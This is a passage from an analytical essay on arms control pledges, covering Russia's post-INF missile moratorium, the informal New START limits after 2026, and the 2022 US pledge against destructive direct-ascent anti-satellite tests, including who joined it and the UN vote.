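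President Vladimir Putin then pledged that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned types in "any given region" until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to make the same promise. Washington and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost immediately (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). By 2019 the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with the 9M729 missile. If that was right, Russia was breaking its pledge from the start, and a matching American pledge would have left Russia with a monopoly.

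The United States also wanted missiles of its own. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested one that the treaty would have prohibited, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A Russian moratorium might therefore have been poorly received even if NATO had believed it.

In October 2020 Putin tried to answer the charge of cheating by suggesting that NATO inspectors visit Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that it held no 9M729s. In return, Russian inspectors would visit American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland, where Russia suspected that the launchers could also fire offensive missiles. The visits would have added evidence to a pledge that had come with none, although the 9M729 is mobile and could have been elsewhere in Russia.

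In December 2021 Russia put the offer into a draft agreement with different terms, under which neither country would deploy the missiles outside its own territory, or in places on its territory from which they could hit the other country. The terms were the same for both countries but favoured Russia. Missiles in western Russia can reach much of Europe but not the United States, so Russia could have kept them there, while the United States could not have stationed any in Europe to counter them.

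In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and transparency. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the United States broke off the talks.

On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it, TASS reported. The ministry pointed to the Typhon, an American launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US Army had taken the launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and to an exercise in Australia in July 2025. The ministry also cited the testing of another American missile beyond 499 kilometers. In 2024, the United States and Germany had agreed to station Typhons and a hypersonic missile in Germany.

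These deployments gave Russia a plausible reason to say that its condition was no longer met. But the timing suggests that Russian plans mattered too. The Typhon had reached the Philippines more than a year before the ministry's announcement. In November 2024, while the moratorium was still nominally in place, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Three days before the announcement, Putin said serial production had begun, and Belarus was preparing to host the missile. Russia had chosen a condition vague enough that it could decide when an exercise counted as a deployment, and it made that decision when it had a missile ready to deploy.

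Russia's defense ministry announced in December 2025 that the Oreshnik had entered service in Belarus. The United States withdrew Typhon launchers from Japan after an exercise in autumn 2025, but in February 2026 it agreed with the Philippines to send more advanced missile systems there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). That same month, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that Russia would respond if the Typhon were stationed in Japan.

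### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, mainly those on long-range missiles and bombers. Inspections and regular data exchanges helped each side check the other's compliance. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States announced that it would also keep to the limits, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*.

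This exchange required little of the United States, which considered itself legally bound by the limits anyway. It also gave the United States much less information than the treaty had. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* quotes the State Department as reporting that Russia's refusal to follow the verification rules made it difficult to assess whether Russia was within the limits.

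On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called it a "good idea." But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that no formal American answer had arrived by February 4, 2026, the day before the treaty expired. On February 5, Trump wrote that he wanted a new and better treaty instead.

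The next day in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department argued that New START had left out Russia's tactical weapons, whose superior numbers put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage." He said a new agreement would have to cover those weapons and Russia's novel long-range weapons, and deal with China's growing arsenal. According to The Washington Times (2026), he said the speed of China's expansion had made the 2010 limits irrelevant.

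The imbalance in tactical nuclear weapons was partly a legacy of 1991. Bush and Gorbachev had kept these weapons out of formal negotiations, and the two countries never followed their pledges with ceilings or a shared count. As a result, 35 years later the weapons became an American argument against extending limits on other weapons.

Briefly, it seemed that both countries might keep the limits without saying so. American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but on February 17 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement." He added that the matter was still up to the president.

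Russia's position also shifted within days. Before the treaty expired, its Foreign Ministry said the two countries were no longer bound by the limits or by their earlier declarations. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia was keeping its moratorium "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits." Russia had offered a one-year exchange of pledges but was now making an open-ended, conditional pledge alone.

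Neither country can now readily verify whether the other is within the old limits. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't count the warheads on each missile, which inspectors checked up close under New START. The United States could add stored warheads to missiles it already has, and DiNanno said this reserve was available if the president chose to use it. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. This is evidence of preparation to exceed the limits, but not of a decision to do so.

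Diplomacy made little progress during the rest of 2026. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the American wish to use that reserve, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026). A source told Kommersant that by August the two countries were not discussing the subject and Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. In November Russia and its closest allies regretted in a declaration that nobody had taken up the idea of preserving the limits, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

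On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The declaration did not restore the limits or commit anyone to stay below them, and Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

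### Why Moscow answered in 1991 and Washington later did not

Bush's proposal addressed a danger that both governments wanted to remove. A stolen Soviet warhead would have threatened Moscow at least as much as Washington, so both sides gained when the Soviet military moved its weapons to safer places. Russia's later offers covered missiles and warheads that each government wanted to have for use against the other, or at least for bargaining, so restraint by one side could look like an advantage for the other.

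Important people in both militaries also thought they could do without the weapons covered by the 1991 pledges. By contrast, the United States was starting to build intermediate-range missiles when Putin proposed his moratorium. It had gone without them for three decades, while China, which had never joined the 1987 treaty, built a large force of them. The American military wanted them especially for Asia.

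Concern about China only partly explains the American refusal in 2019. Putin's original pledge applied region by region, so the United States could have accepted it for Europe and still placed missiles in Asia, though Russia might then have deployed its own there. The dispute over the 9M729 better explains NATO's response, since the alliance believed that Russia already had the missiles it was promising not to deploy in Europe.

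Accusations of cheating had not prevented cooperation in 1991. Two years earlier the Soviet government had admitted that a large radar in Siberia violated a treaty on missile defenses, and the United States had long accused it of keeping biological weapons. But Bush could risk being deceived about tactical weapons because the American cuts removed arms of limited value and left the United States with thousands of long-range warheads to deter an attack. In 2019, accepting a false pledge would have meant that the United States gave up a new capability while Russia kept its own.

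China's nuclear build-up matters most for New START. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and expected over 1,000 by 2030. American officials who think the United States must deter Russia and China together see a limit shared only with Russia as a growing disadvantage. Perry World House names this concern and the war in Ukraine as key obstacles to extending the treaty's limits. China refuses to join talks until the two larger nuclear powers make deeper cuts, so an American demand to include China can block an agreement with Russia indefinitely.

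Even so, these reasons are much stronger against another long treaty than against the single year Putin offered. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could add warheads to its missiles quickly if the limits disappeared. The United States would then face a rapid Russian expansion on top of the Chinese one. Waiting a year would have done little harm if the United States was not ready to expand its arsenal immediately, and it could have used the time to negotiate or prepare. The administration may have thought that accepting would weaken its demand for a broader agreement, but it has not explained why a temporary limit would.

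## The 2022 US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests and who joined it

Almost forty years before the American anti-satellite pledge of April 2022, the Soviet Union made a similar offer. It had a working anti-satellite weapon at the time and the United States did not, so American officials complained that the offer protected a Soviet lead. Russia and China made much the same complaint about the American pledge in 2022.

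### Andropov's moratorium

On August 18, 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told nine visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon into space. Issraelyan (1983), the Soviet representative on the disarmament committee in Geneva, circulated the terms in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983 Addressed to the Chairman*. The pledge would last as long as other countries, including the United States, refrained from "stationing anti-satellite weapons of any type in outer space." Andropov also proposed that both countries scrap their existing anti-satellite systems and develop no new ones.

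The Soviet weapon was co-orbital, meaning it entered orbit, approached its target and exploded. The Soviet Union launched more than a dozen in tests between 1963 and 1982, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). The Americans were developing a direct-ascent weapon, a missile that would launch from an F-15 fighter and climb to hit a satellite without entering orbit.

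Read literally, Andropov's condition did not cover the American missile. But Western experts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* thought he had timed the offer to coincide with the missile's first tests. Moscow later read the condition more broadly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*, the Soviet press agency Novosti warned that an American test against a target in space would force the Soviet Union to end its moratorium.

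Congress had barred President Ronald Reagan from ordering such a test until he certified, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate strict limits on anti-satellite weapons. He did so on August 20, 1985, and added that testing could give the Soviet Union an incentive to reach agreements (Reagan Library, 1985). On September 13 an F-15 pilot fired a missile that destroyed an American satellite called Solwind. The Soviet Union kept its moratorium despite the test.

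In June 1985 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 193 to ban tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985). The Senate preferred a looser rule that allowed tests if the president certified they were needed. In December, Congress put a ban into a catchall spending bill, to last as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. Peace Magazine called it the first significant mutual constraint on the superpower arms race since SALT II. Congress had made Andropov's unilateral pledge reciprocal, against the president's wishes.

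In August and September 1986 the Pentagon partly got around the ban by testing the missile with its heat-seeking sensor aimed at stars, which the law did not forbid.

That August Congress also fought over renewing the ban. The Senate set aside a proposal to renew it by 55 votes to 43. Five days later the House approved one by 222 to 197, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 748* (1986). On August 16 Reagan said in a radio address that he would veto the House's defense bill if it reached him in a similar form. He objected to the anti-satellite ban, among other provisions, and called it "inexplicable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Assails House Defense Bill as Peril to Nation*. In October, on the eve of the Reykjavik summit, the two sides reached a compromise that averted the veto. House leaders gave up their limits on nuclear testing, but the anti-satellite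 ban survived, according to Papers Past's *Reagan's military budget cut*.

The Reagan administration kept trying to end the testing ban. The White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) argued that the Soviet halt was "possible only because they have a proven and deployed ASAT," and that Moscow would refrain from testing for as long as this restrained the United States. It said the Pentagon planned three tests against targets in space in 1988. In May 1987 the House voted 229 to 188 to continue the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rebuffs Reagan on Arms*.

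In 1988 the administration canceled the program. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) attributes the cancellation to budgetary, technical and political concerns. The air force had planned to deploy 112 missiles, but the manufacturer built only 15.

Like the 1992 law that stopped the Icecap nuclear test, the congressional ban blocked tests that the Pentagon wanted to conduct. It is less clear how much Andropov's pledge contributed to this. The program was also in trouble over its cost and technology, as the White House admitted in a March 1986 statement, although it blamed many of the problems on the ban. The Soviet pledge did at least let the program's opponents in Congress make their ban conditional on Soviet restraint, so it looked less one-sided.

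### Five destroyed satellites

The four countries that have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles all hit their own.

| Date | State | Satellite | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Solwind P78-1 | 285 pieces |
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C | 3,536 pieces |
| February 2008 | United States | USA-193 | 174 pieces |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R | Hundreds of pieces |
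| November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408 | More than 1,800 pieces |

The Chinese figure comes from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), which counts pieces larger than 10 centimeters as trackable. Early counts tend to be low because radars need time to find and catalog the fragments. The early figure of 1,500 for the Russian test comes from U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), which also predicted hundreds of thousands of smaller pieces.

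Altitude largely determines how long the debris lasts. China hit its satellite 865 kilometers up, where the air is too thin to slow the fragments much, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later. The United States hit its satellite in 2008 at roughly 250 kilometers, where drag brings debris down far sooner. By April 2022 only one trackable piece remained from the Indian test. In June 2022 the International Space Station had to maneuver to avoid debris from the Russian test. Much of that debris had fallen by the end of the year, according to SIPRI, but hundreds of cataloged fragments were still in orbit.

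In *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, Samson and Brett (2026) count 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from all anti-satellite tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. The Chinese test of 2007 and the Russian test of 2021 produced about three quarters of these pieces, and the two American tests in the table produced less than a tenth.

Kimball cites a count of 16 destructive tests since 1968, so the five direct-ascent tests are a minority. Most of the others were presumably Soviet tests of the co-orbital weapon.

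### What the wording permits

The American pledge covers only "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing," according to the White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing* (2022). It does not cover non-destructive tests, tests of other kinds of anti-satellite weapons, or the use of these missiles outside testing.

The pledge covers only "destructive" tests, so it allows tests that leave the target intact. Panda and Silverstein (2022) pointed out in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* that the United States may still fire at a simulated target in space, as Russia had done before November 2021. The United States may also fire past a real target. Between 1964 and 1970, it tested an anti-satellite missile called Program 437 about ten times by firing it close to old rocket stages and other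 objects in orbit. The missile was designed to carry a nuclear warhead that would probably have destroyed anything within eight kilometers, so a near miss was enough to show that it worked.

A fly-by is a less useful test of a modern interceptor, which has to strike its target. But the United States can practice hits by testing its missile defenses. The targets in those tests are ballistic missiles, which never reach orbit, so the fragments fall back to Earth. Missile defense interceptors and anti-satellite missiles use nearly the same technology. In 2008 the navy destroyed the satellite USA-193 with an SM-3, a ship-based missile defense interceptor, after making a "one-time software modification" to three of them. The Secure World Foundation notes that a rival cannot verify whether the navy has modified any others.

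The pledge covers only "direct-ascent" weapons, not co-orbital ones. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* observed that the United States could apparently still use one satellite to destroy another in a test. The Soviet weapon worked this way, and such a test would create the same kind of debris. The pledge also doesn't cover lasers, jammers or cyberattacks, though these need not create debris.

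The pledge covers only tests, so the United States remains free to develop, build and deploy these missiles, and to fire them in a war. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, which urges Washington to keep the pledge, acknowledges that the pledge does not rule out wartime use. The pledge may also leave a gap in peacetime. In 2008 the American government said it was shooting down a failed satellite to keep its toxic fuel from reaching the ground, not to test a weapon. A future government could describe a similar shot the same way.

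The pledge is stricter than the Pentagon's earlier instruction on debris because it has no exception for tests at low altitudes. In July 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had instructed the military to limit "long-lived" debris in its space operations. A test at the altitude of the 2008 shot might have been acceptable under that instruction, because the debris would not have stayed up for long.

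### Why Washington acted in 2022

Russia's anti-satellite test of November 15, 2021, was the immediate cause of the pledge. Its debris forced crew members on the International Space Station, including Russians, to take shelter. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022), the National Space Council, chaired by Vice President Kamala Harris, held its first meeting under the Biden administration about two weeks later. Harris told National Security Council staff to work with the Pentagon and the State Department on proposals for norms in space. The missile pledge was the first result, and it came a month before a new UN working group on threats in space first met.

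The military had its own reasons to support the pledge. American forces rely heavily on satellites, so they have more to lose from debris than most militaries do. Austin's memo, written four months before the Russian test, shows that the Pentagon was already concerned about debris.

These missiles also have drawbacks as weapons. The victim would know at once who had attacked, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites. Armed forces increasingly use large networks of small satellites, so destroying one achieves less than it once did. Panda and Silverstein thought the United States was much more likely to find other anti-satellite weapons useful. They answered critics who wanted to keep the option open by arguing that the pledge largely put into words what Washington had been doing since 2008.

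The pledge also had a diplomatic motive. For years Russia and China had promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States opposed the draft as unverifiable but offered no alternative, so it was often on the defensive in UN votes, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The United States and its allies then began to argue for rules about behavior instead of hardware. Rules about hardware are harder to define because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. The pledge gave them a simple example of a rule about behavior, soon after Russia's own anti-satellite test had drawn attention to the issue.

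The United States seems to have given up little it wanted, which would make the pledge a weak signal of goodwill toward Russia and China.

### Who followed

Canada was the first to join, in May 2022. Maryse Ducharme, a Canadian defense official, later said at a conference that a destructive test is easy to recognize and attribute. Each total in the table includes the United States.

| Date | Total | New since the previous row |
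|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1 | United States |
| May 2022 | 2 | Canada |
| Early October 2022 | 7 | New Zealand, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom, South Korea |
| November 2022 | 9 | Australia, Switzerland |
| June 2023 | 13 | Italy and three other EU members |
| October 2023 | 37 | The other 22 EU members, Costa Rica, Norway |
| November 2024 | 38 | One more state |

The count of seven comes from The National and the count of 13 from SpaceNews (2023). The largest increase came in the summer and autumn of 2023. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* reported that by October 20 the list included every member of the European Union. The 27 EU members, apparently acting partly as a bloc, made up almost three quarters of the total. Companies also offered support, and by January 2025 the industry statement had 54 signatories from 17 countries.

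Few countries joined the pledge after October 2023. The Secure World Foundation counted 38 countries in November 2024, and in January 2025 it counted the United States and 37 others, the same total. No later count is higher. The foundation's page on space security initiatives gives an October 2025 figure for another pledge, but its figure for this one still dates from November 2024. In October 2026 the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* put the number of adherents at about three dozen.

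The pledge has not spread to Russia, China or India, the only other states that have destroyed a satellite.

Some of the states that joined the pledge could probably build an anti-satellite missile. In 2022 Panda and Silverstein advised Washington to concentrate on France, Israel and Japan, which have much of the necessary technology, and on India. France and Japan joined, and Japan's pledge has some substance because its destroyers carry versions of the SM-3 interceptor. Israel, which developed its Arrow-3 interceptor with the United States, was not among the 37 states that had joined by October 2023.

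Samson and Brett's report covers a wider group of 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites, including jamming and cyberattacks. Seven of them had made the pledge by October 2023: the United States, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Russia had not. Those among the 13 that followed the United States are all its allies, so their decisions may reflect their relations with Washington more than the appeal of restraint.

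For most of the remaining followers the promise changes nothing in practice. Costa Rica has had no army since the 1940s.

Russia has a competing pledge. Like the US pledge, it has attracted a few dozen states but not the main rival of the country that proposed it. In October 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in outer space, and by October 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries that had made the same promise. In 2014 the General Assembly passed a resolution encouraging states to consider the pledge, with 126 votes in favor, 46 abstentions and 4 votes against, including that of the United States.

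### The vote on Resolution 77/41

In the autumn of 2022 the United States took its pledge to the UN General Assembly. Ten other countries, including Brazil, Liberia and Ukraine, sponsored the draft resolution. Support from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was essential to the result, according to a study by Ching Wei Sooi for the Secure World Foundation.

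In the first of the resolution's three operative paragraphs, the UN General Assembly calls for national pledges with the same limits as the American one. In the second, it describes such a commitment as an "urgent, initial measure." In the third, it asks states to develop further steps, including "additional moratoriums," that could contribute to legally binding agreements. It also recognizes in the preamble that other kinds of anti-satellite weapon might do similar harm. These passages made it easier for governments that wanted a treaty to vote in favor.

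The committee on disarmament approved the draft on November 1 by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on December 7 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. India abstained both times.

The eight opponents in the committee were Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. According to the Arms Control Association, they objected that the United States had already acquired the ability to destroy satellites with missiles. In a joint statement, Russia, China and five other states called the proposal "insufficient," though they conceded that a political commitment was "a step in the right direction." They wanted a legally binding treaty first.

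Sooi interviewed officials from several countries, including Russia and China, about their votes. Opponents of the resolution also resented language they considered moralizing, and some were suspicious because of past American statements. One interviewee said that before the war in Ukraine there had been signs of a compromise to begin with norms and work toward a treaty, but that the confrontation between the great powers had made this very hard.

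The case for a treaty first is less persuasive because the Russian and Chinese draft does not deal with anti-satellite missiles. Its title refers to the use of force against objects in space, but Panda and Silverstein noted that neither government accepts that direct-ascent missiles are space weapons. The draft mainly targets weapons in orbit, where both governments fear American missile defenses. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side favors binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

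The abstaining states had different reasons. Pakistan called the draft "piecemeal." Others preferred a binding treaty or thought debris was a matter for the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, according to the Secure World Foundation. India had destroyed a satellite three years earlier, and it may have been reluctant to condemn such tests or to join Russia and China in opposing a ban. Many states that voted in favor also found the resolution too narrow but accepted it as a beginning.

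More than a hundred governments voted for the resolution but did not make the pledge it recommends. Audrey Schaffer, a White House official, told a conference in June 2023 that the vote showed strong support but that a norm needed "a critical mass of nations" to commit. Hyerin Kim, a South Korean diplomat, said governments that had not pledged needed time to review the domestic effects. Sooi found that developing countries often lacked the technical and legal experts to work out what a commitment would mean, which made it harder for diplomats to persuade their governments.

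That explanation is plausible for the first year or two. It is less convincing now, because only one state has joined since October 2023. A government without rockets gains little by making the pledge, and it may prefer not to choose between the US and Russian pledges.

### Whether the pledge favors states that have tested

The opponents' complaint about American capability is serious. A state that has already destroyed a satellite knows that its missile works. If everyone then stops testing, newcomers can never be equally sure of theirs. The White House made this argument in 1987, when it said that the United States needed more than one successful test against a real target.

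Supporters of the pledge answer that debris can hit any country's satellite, whoever created it, so states with few satellites and no anti-satellite weapons also benefit when tests stop. They add that newcomers would be giving up a weapon of shrinking military value. This argument also applies to the United States, which makes its sacrifice look smaller.

The complaint is weak when it comes from Russia or China. Both have destroyed satellites, Russia only five months before the American pledge, so a general halt would preserve their position as well. The same is true of India. Iran has a stronger complaint because it has never tested such a weapon, and a halt would prevent it from doing so.

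Russia and China could make a stronger objection about missile defense. The United States can keep practicing the same kind of interception against ballistic missiles, using a type of interceptor it has already fired at a satellite. Russia and China can do the same if they test their own missile defenses, but the pledge restricts a country with a large missile defense program less than a country without one.

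Some supporters want to answer the complaint by banning more. Mark Mozena, an executive at Planet, which operates hundreds of satellites, told the June 2023 conference that governments should prohibit all debris-creating weapons, including their testing and use. Ducharme said Canada would support a binding ban on the tests. A ban on use would restrict the United States much more than the 2022 pledge does, because it would rule out firing missile defense interceptors at an enemy's satellites in a war.

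## What the anti-satellite pledge has restrained since 2022

Since Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, no state is known to have conducted another destructive direct-ascent test. In September 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) still called the Russian test the most recent. China tested a space weapon the following month, but fired it from orbit, so this was not a direct-ascent test. The United States has apparently kept its pledge for more than four and a half years, and foreign radars would very probably have detected the debris from a breach.

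### The tests that continued

Militaries have kept practicing in ways the pledge allows. China announced missile defense tests in June 2022 and April 2023. In April 2024 American destroyers fired SM-3 interceptors, the type that destroyed a satellite in 2008, at Iranian missiles. Such firings use nearly the same technology as an anti-satellite test. New missiles have also appeared, including China's mobile HQ-29. It can hit targets 2,000 kilometers up, according to a Chinese military magazine cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

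Satellites have been approaching one another in orbit more often. These maneuvers can be used to inspect or refuel a satellite, but also to rehearse an attack. In March 2025 American officials accused China of practicing "dogfighting" with five spacecraft. Raju (2026) objects in *Space security governance* that all five belonged to China and that nothing about the maneuvers showed preparation for combat. The United States also carried out close approaches that year, with Britain in September and with France in December.

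States have also used weapons that interfere with satellites without breaking them. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes large-scale jamming and spoofing (faking) of signals by Russia and Iran. Samson and Brett found that the only anti-satellite weapons states were using in active conflicts were non-destructive.

China went further in a test in late October 2026, when one of its satellites, hundreds of kilometers up, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had tried to disguise the test by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not respond to requests for comment.

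The weapon's purpose is unclear. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters report in which one source described a system that could attack another satellite. Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. The American pledge would not have prohibited such a test even if China had adopted it, because the weapon was already in orbit.

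### Why nobody has destroyed a satellite

Long gaps between destructive direct-ascent tests were normal before the pledge. More than 21 years passed between the American test of 1985 and the Chinese test of 2007, and 11 between the American interception of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019.

The present gap in testing is weak evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone, because a gap this long would not be surprising if the pledge had done nothing. States conducted four of these tests between January 2007 and November 2021, or about 0.27 a year. If tests happened at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in t years would be e^(−rt). For the roughly 4.6 years since the pledge, that chance would be about 29 percent. At the lower rate since 1985, five tests in 36 years, it would be about 53 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because governments plan their tests.

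It is also hard to identify any country that the pledge restrained. Even the Secure World Foundation, which had campaigned for it, said the pledge confirmed an implicit American policy dating from 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). Russia, China and India have held back without making the pledge. It may have made a test more politically damaging for them, but none of the three has given that as a reason.

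Fear of debris probably explains more of the restraint than the pledge does. The risk to a state's own spacecraft has grown as low orbits have filled up. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in December 2026 that the United States was launching more than 200 satellites in three months, about half as many as in the previous decade. China is also building large satellite networks, and it keeps a crew on its space station.

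The Federation of American Scientists adds that these tests have little military value, for four reasons:

- The debris is indiscriminate and can last for years. It may damage satellites on which the testing state's own forces depend. A state that relies less on space could still alienate allies and partners that rely on it more.
- Everyone knows who conducted the test, so the state risks political isolation. A test is also a poor way to coerce one adversary, because it threatens everybody else's satellites as well.
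- A test tells rivals little they don't know. They already watch each other's missile defenses in parades, in open-source assessments and in combat.
- A state can gain confidence in its weapon by other means, such as simulations and tests against ballistic missiles.

The argument about confidence depends on satellites being easier targets than missiles. A satellite follows a predictable path, can't maneuver much and can be attacked at a time the attacker chooses, while a missile may arrive without warning, surrounded by decoys. Reaching a satellite in low orbit isn't especially hard either. A missile can typically lift its payload to an altitude of about half its range, so one with a range of 2,000 kilometers could reach about 1,000, though it would also need precise tracking data to hit a satellite. Satellites in geostationary orbit, almost 36,000 kilometers up, are beyond nearly all current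 interceptors.

These arguments are persuasive for the United States, Russia and China, which already have tested interceptors and many satellites to lose, but less so for a newcomer. India announced its 2019 test on national television, so being identified was part of the purpose, and the test showed that India had a capability other countries could not be sure of before. India also chose a low altitude, which limited how long the debris lasted. A state with few satellites and no proven interceptor might run a similar test today.

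Low military value also doesn't explain Russia's 2021 test. Russia destroyed the satellite even though it already had a capable missile and had astronauts on the International Space Station. Governments evidently don't always weigh these drawbacks as the federation does, so a public commitment could still be a useful additional obstacle.

### The pledge under the second Trump administration

In 2024 American diplomats were still promoting the pledge. In a statement to the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, the United States welcomed other countries' commitments and called destructive tests an "intentional and irresponsible hazard." In the equivalent passage of its 2025 statement, the United States instead discussed a new UN working group on preventing an arms race in space.

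Donald Trump had returned to office by then, and his officials have apparently neither reaffirmed the pledge nor withdrawn it. In October 2025 the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted non-binding measures that would reduce the risk of miscalculation without restricting its "freedom to operate" in space (United States, 2025). The statement did not mention the anti-satellite pledge. Raju reports that at the same session the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The American delegation objected to the resolution's reference to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty.

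The omission was more striking in July 2026, when the working group met in Geneva. According to the Lowy Institute, the American delegate called the 1967 Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient," rejected bans on technologies as unworkable and listed seven proposals for responsible behavior. The anti-satellite pledge was not among them, even though it is a voluntary rule about behavior that the United States itself invented and dozens of countries have adopted.

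An administration may stop mentioning a policy because it plans to abandon it or because it doesn't want to advertise its predecessor's work, and the evidence favors neither explanation. In September 2026, Smith still treated the pledge as a restriction on the United States, which seems right because nobody has revoked it. But officials no longer ask other governments to join, so the pledge has faded in that respect even if the United States never tests again.

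### Weapons in orbit

On September 14, 2026, Meink told an Air Force conference that the United States now had "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. He refused to elaborate, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference* reports that he would not say whether the weapons physically damage their targets. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested to Smith that Meink might have meant jammers, which leave no debris. She said no government official had publicly acknowledged placing a purpose-built weapon in space before.

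The weapons themselves were less new. Trevithick and Altman recall that the Soviet Union fired an aircraft cannon in orbit in the 1970s. In 2020 American officials accused Russia of launching a projectile from a satellite without hitting anything.

The United States is also developing interceptors that would orbit the Earth and shoot at missiles in flight. They are part of Golden Dome, a missile defense system that Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole country. Trump put its cost at $175 billion, while the independent estimates that Raju cites range from $161 billion to $542 billion. Many experts doubt the orbiting interceptors would be reliable. A policy that Trump issued in December 2025 set a 2028 deadline for a prototype, according to Breaking Defense's *New Trump space policy sets 2028 deadline for moon base* (2025). In his September speech, Meink said contractors had gone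 from a first contract to "flight-ready hardware" in less than a year.

The American pledge doesn't restrict any of this, because it covers only direct-ascent missiles. When reporters asked Trump about the Chinese test on December 1, he replied, "We test weapons in space," but gave no details.

Russia and China had condemned Golden Dome from the beginning. In January 2025 a Russian official said it ended the prospects for reducing strategic nuclear arms. After Meink's disclosure, Russia's Foreign Ministry said Washington was ignoring the possible consequences of a conflict in space (The Straits Times, *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences*, 2026). A day later Russia said there was still time to prevent an arms race (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026).

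On October 21 the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov urged UN members to accept legal obligations not to place any weapon in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Russia's older promise not to be the first to place weapons in space may now be close to worthless. If the American weapons count as weapons in space, Russia can no longer be first and could deploy its own without breaking that promise.

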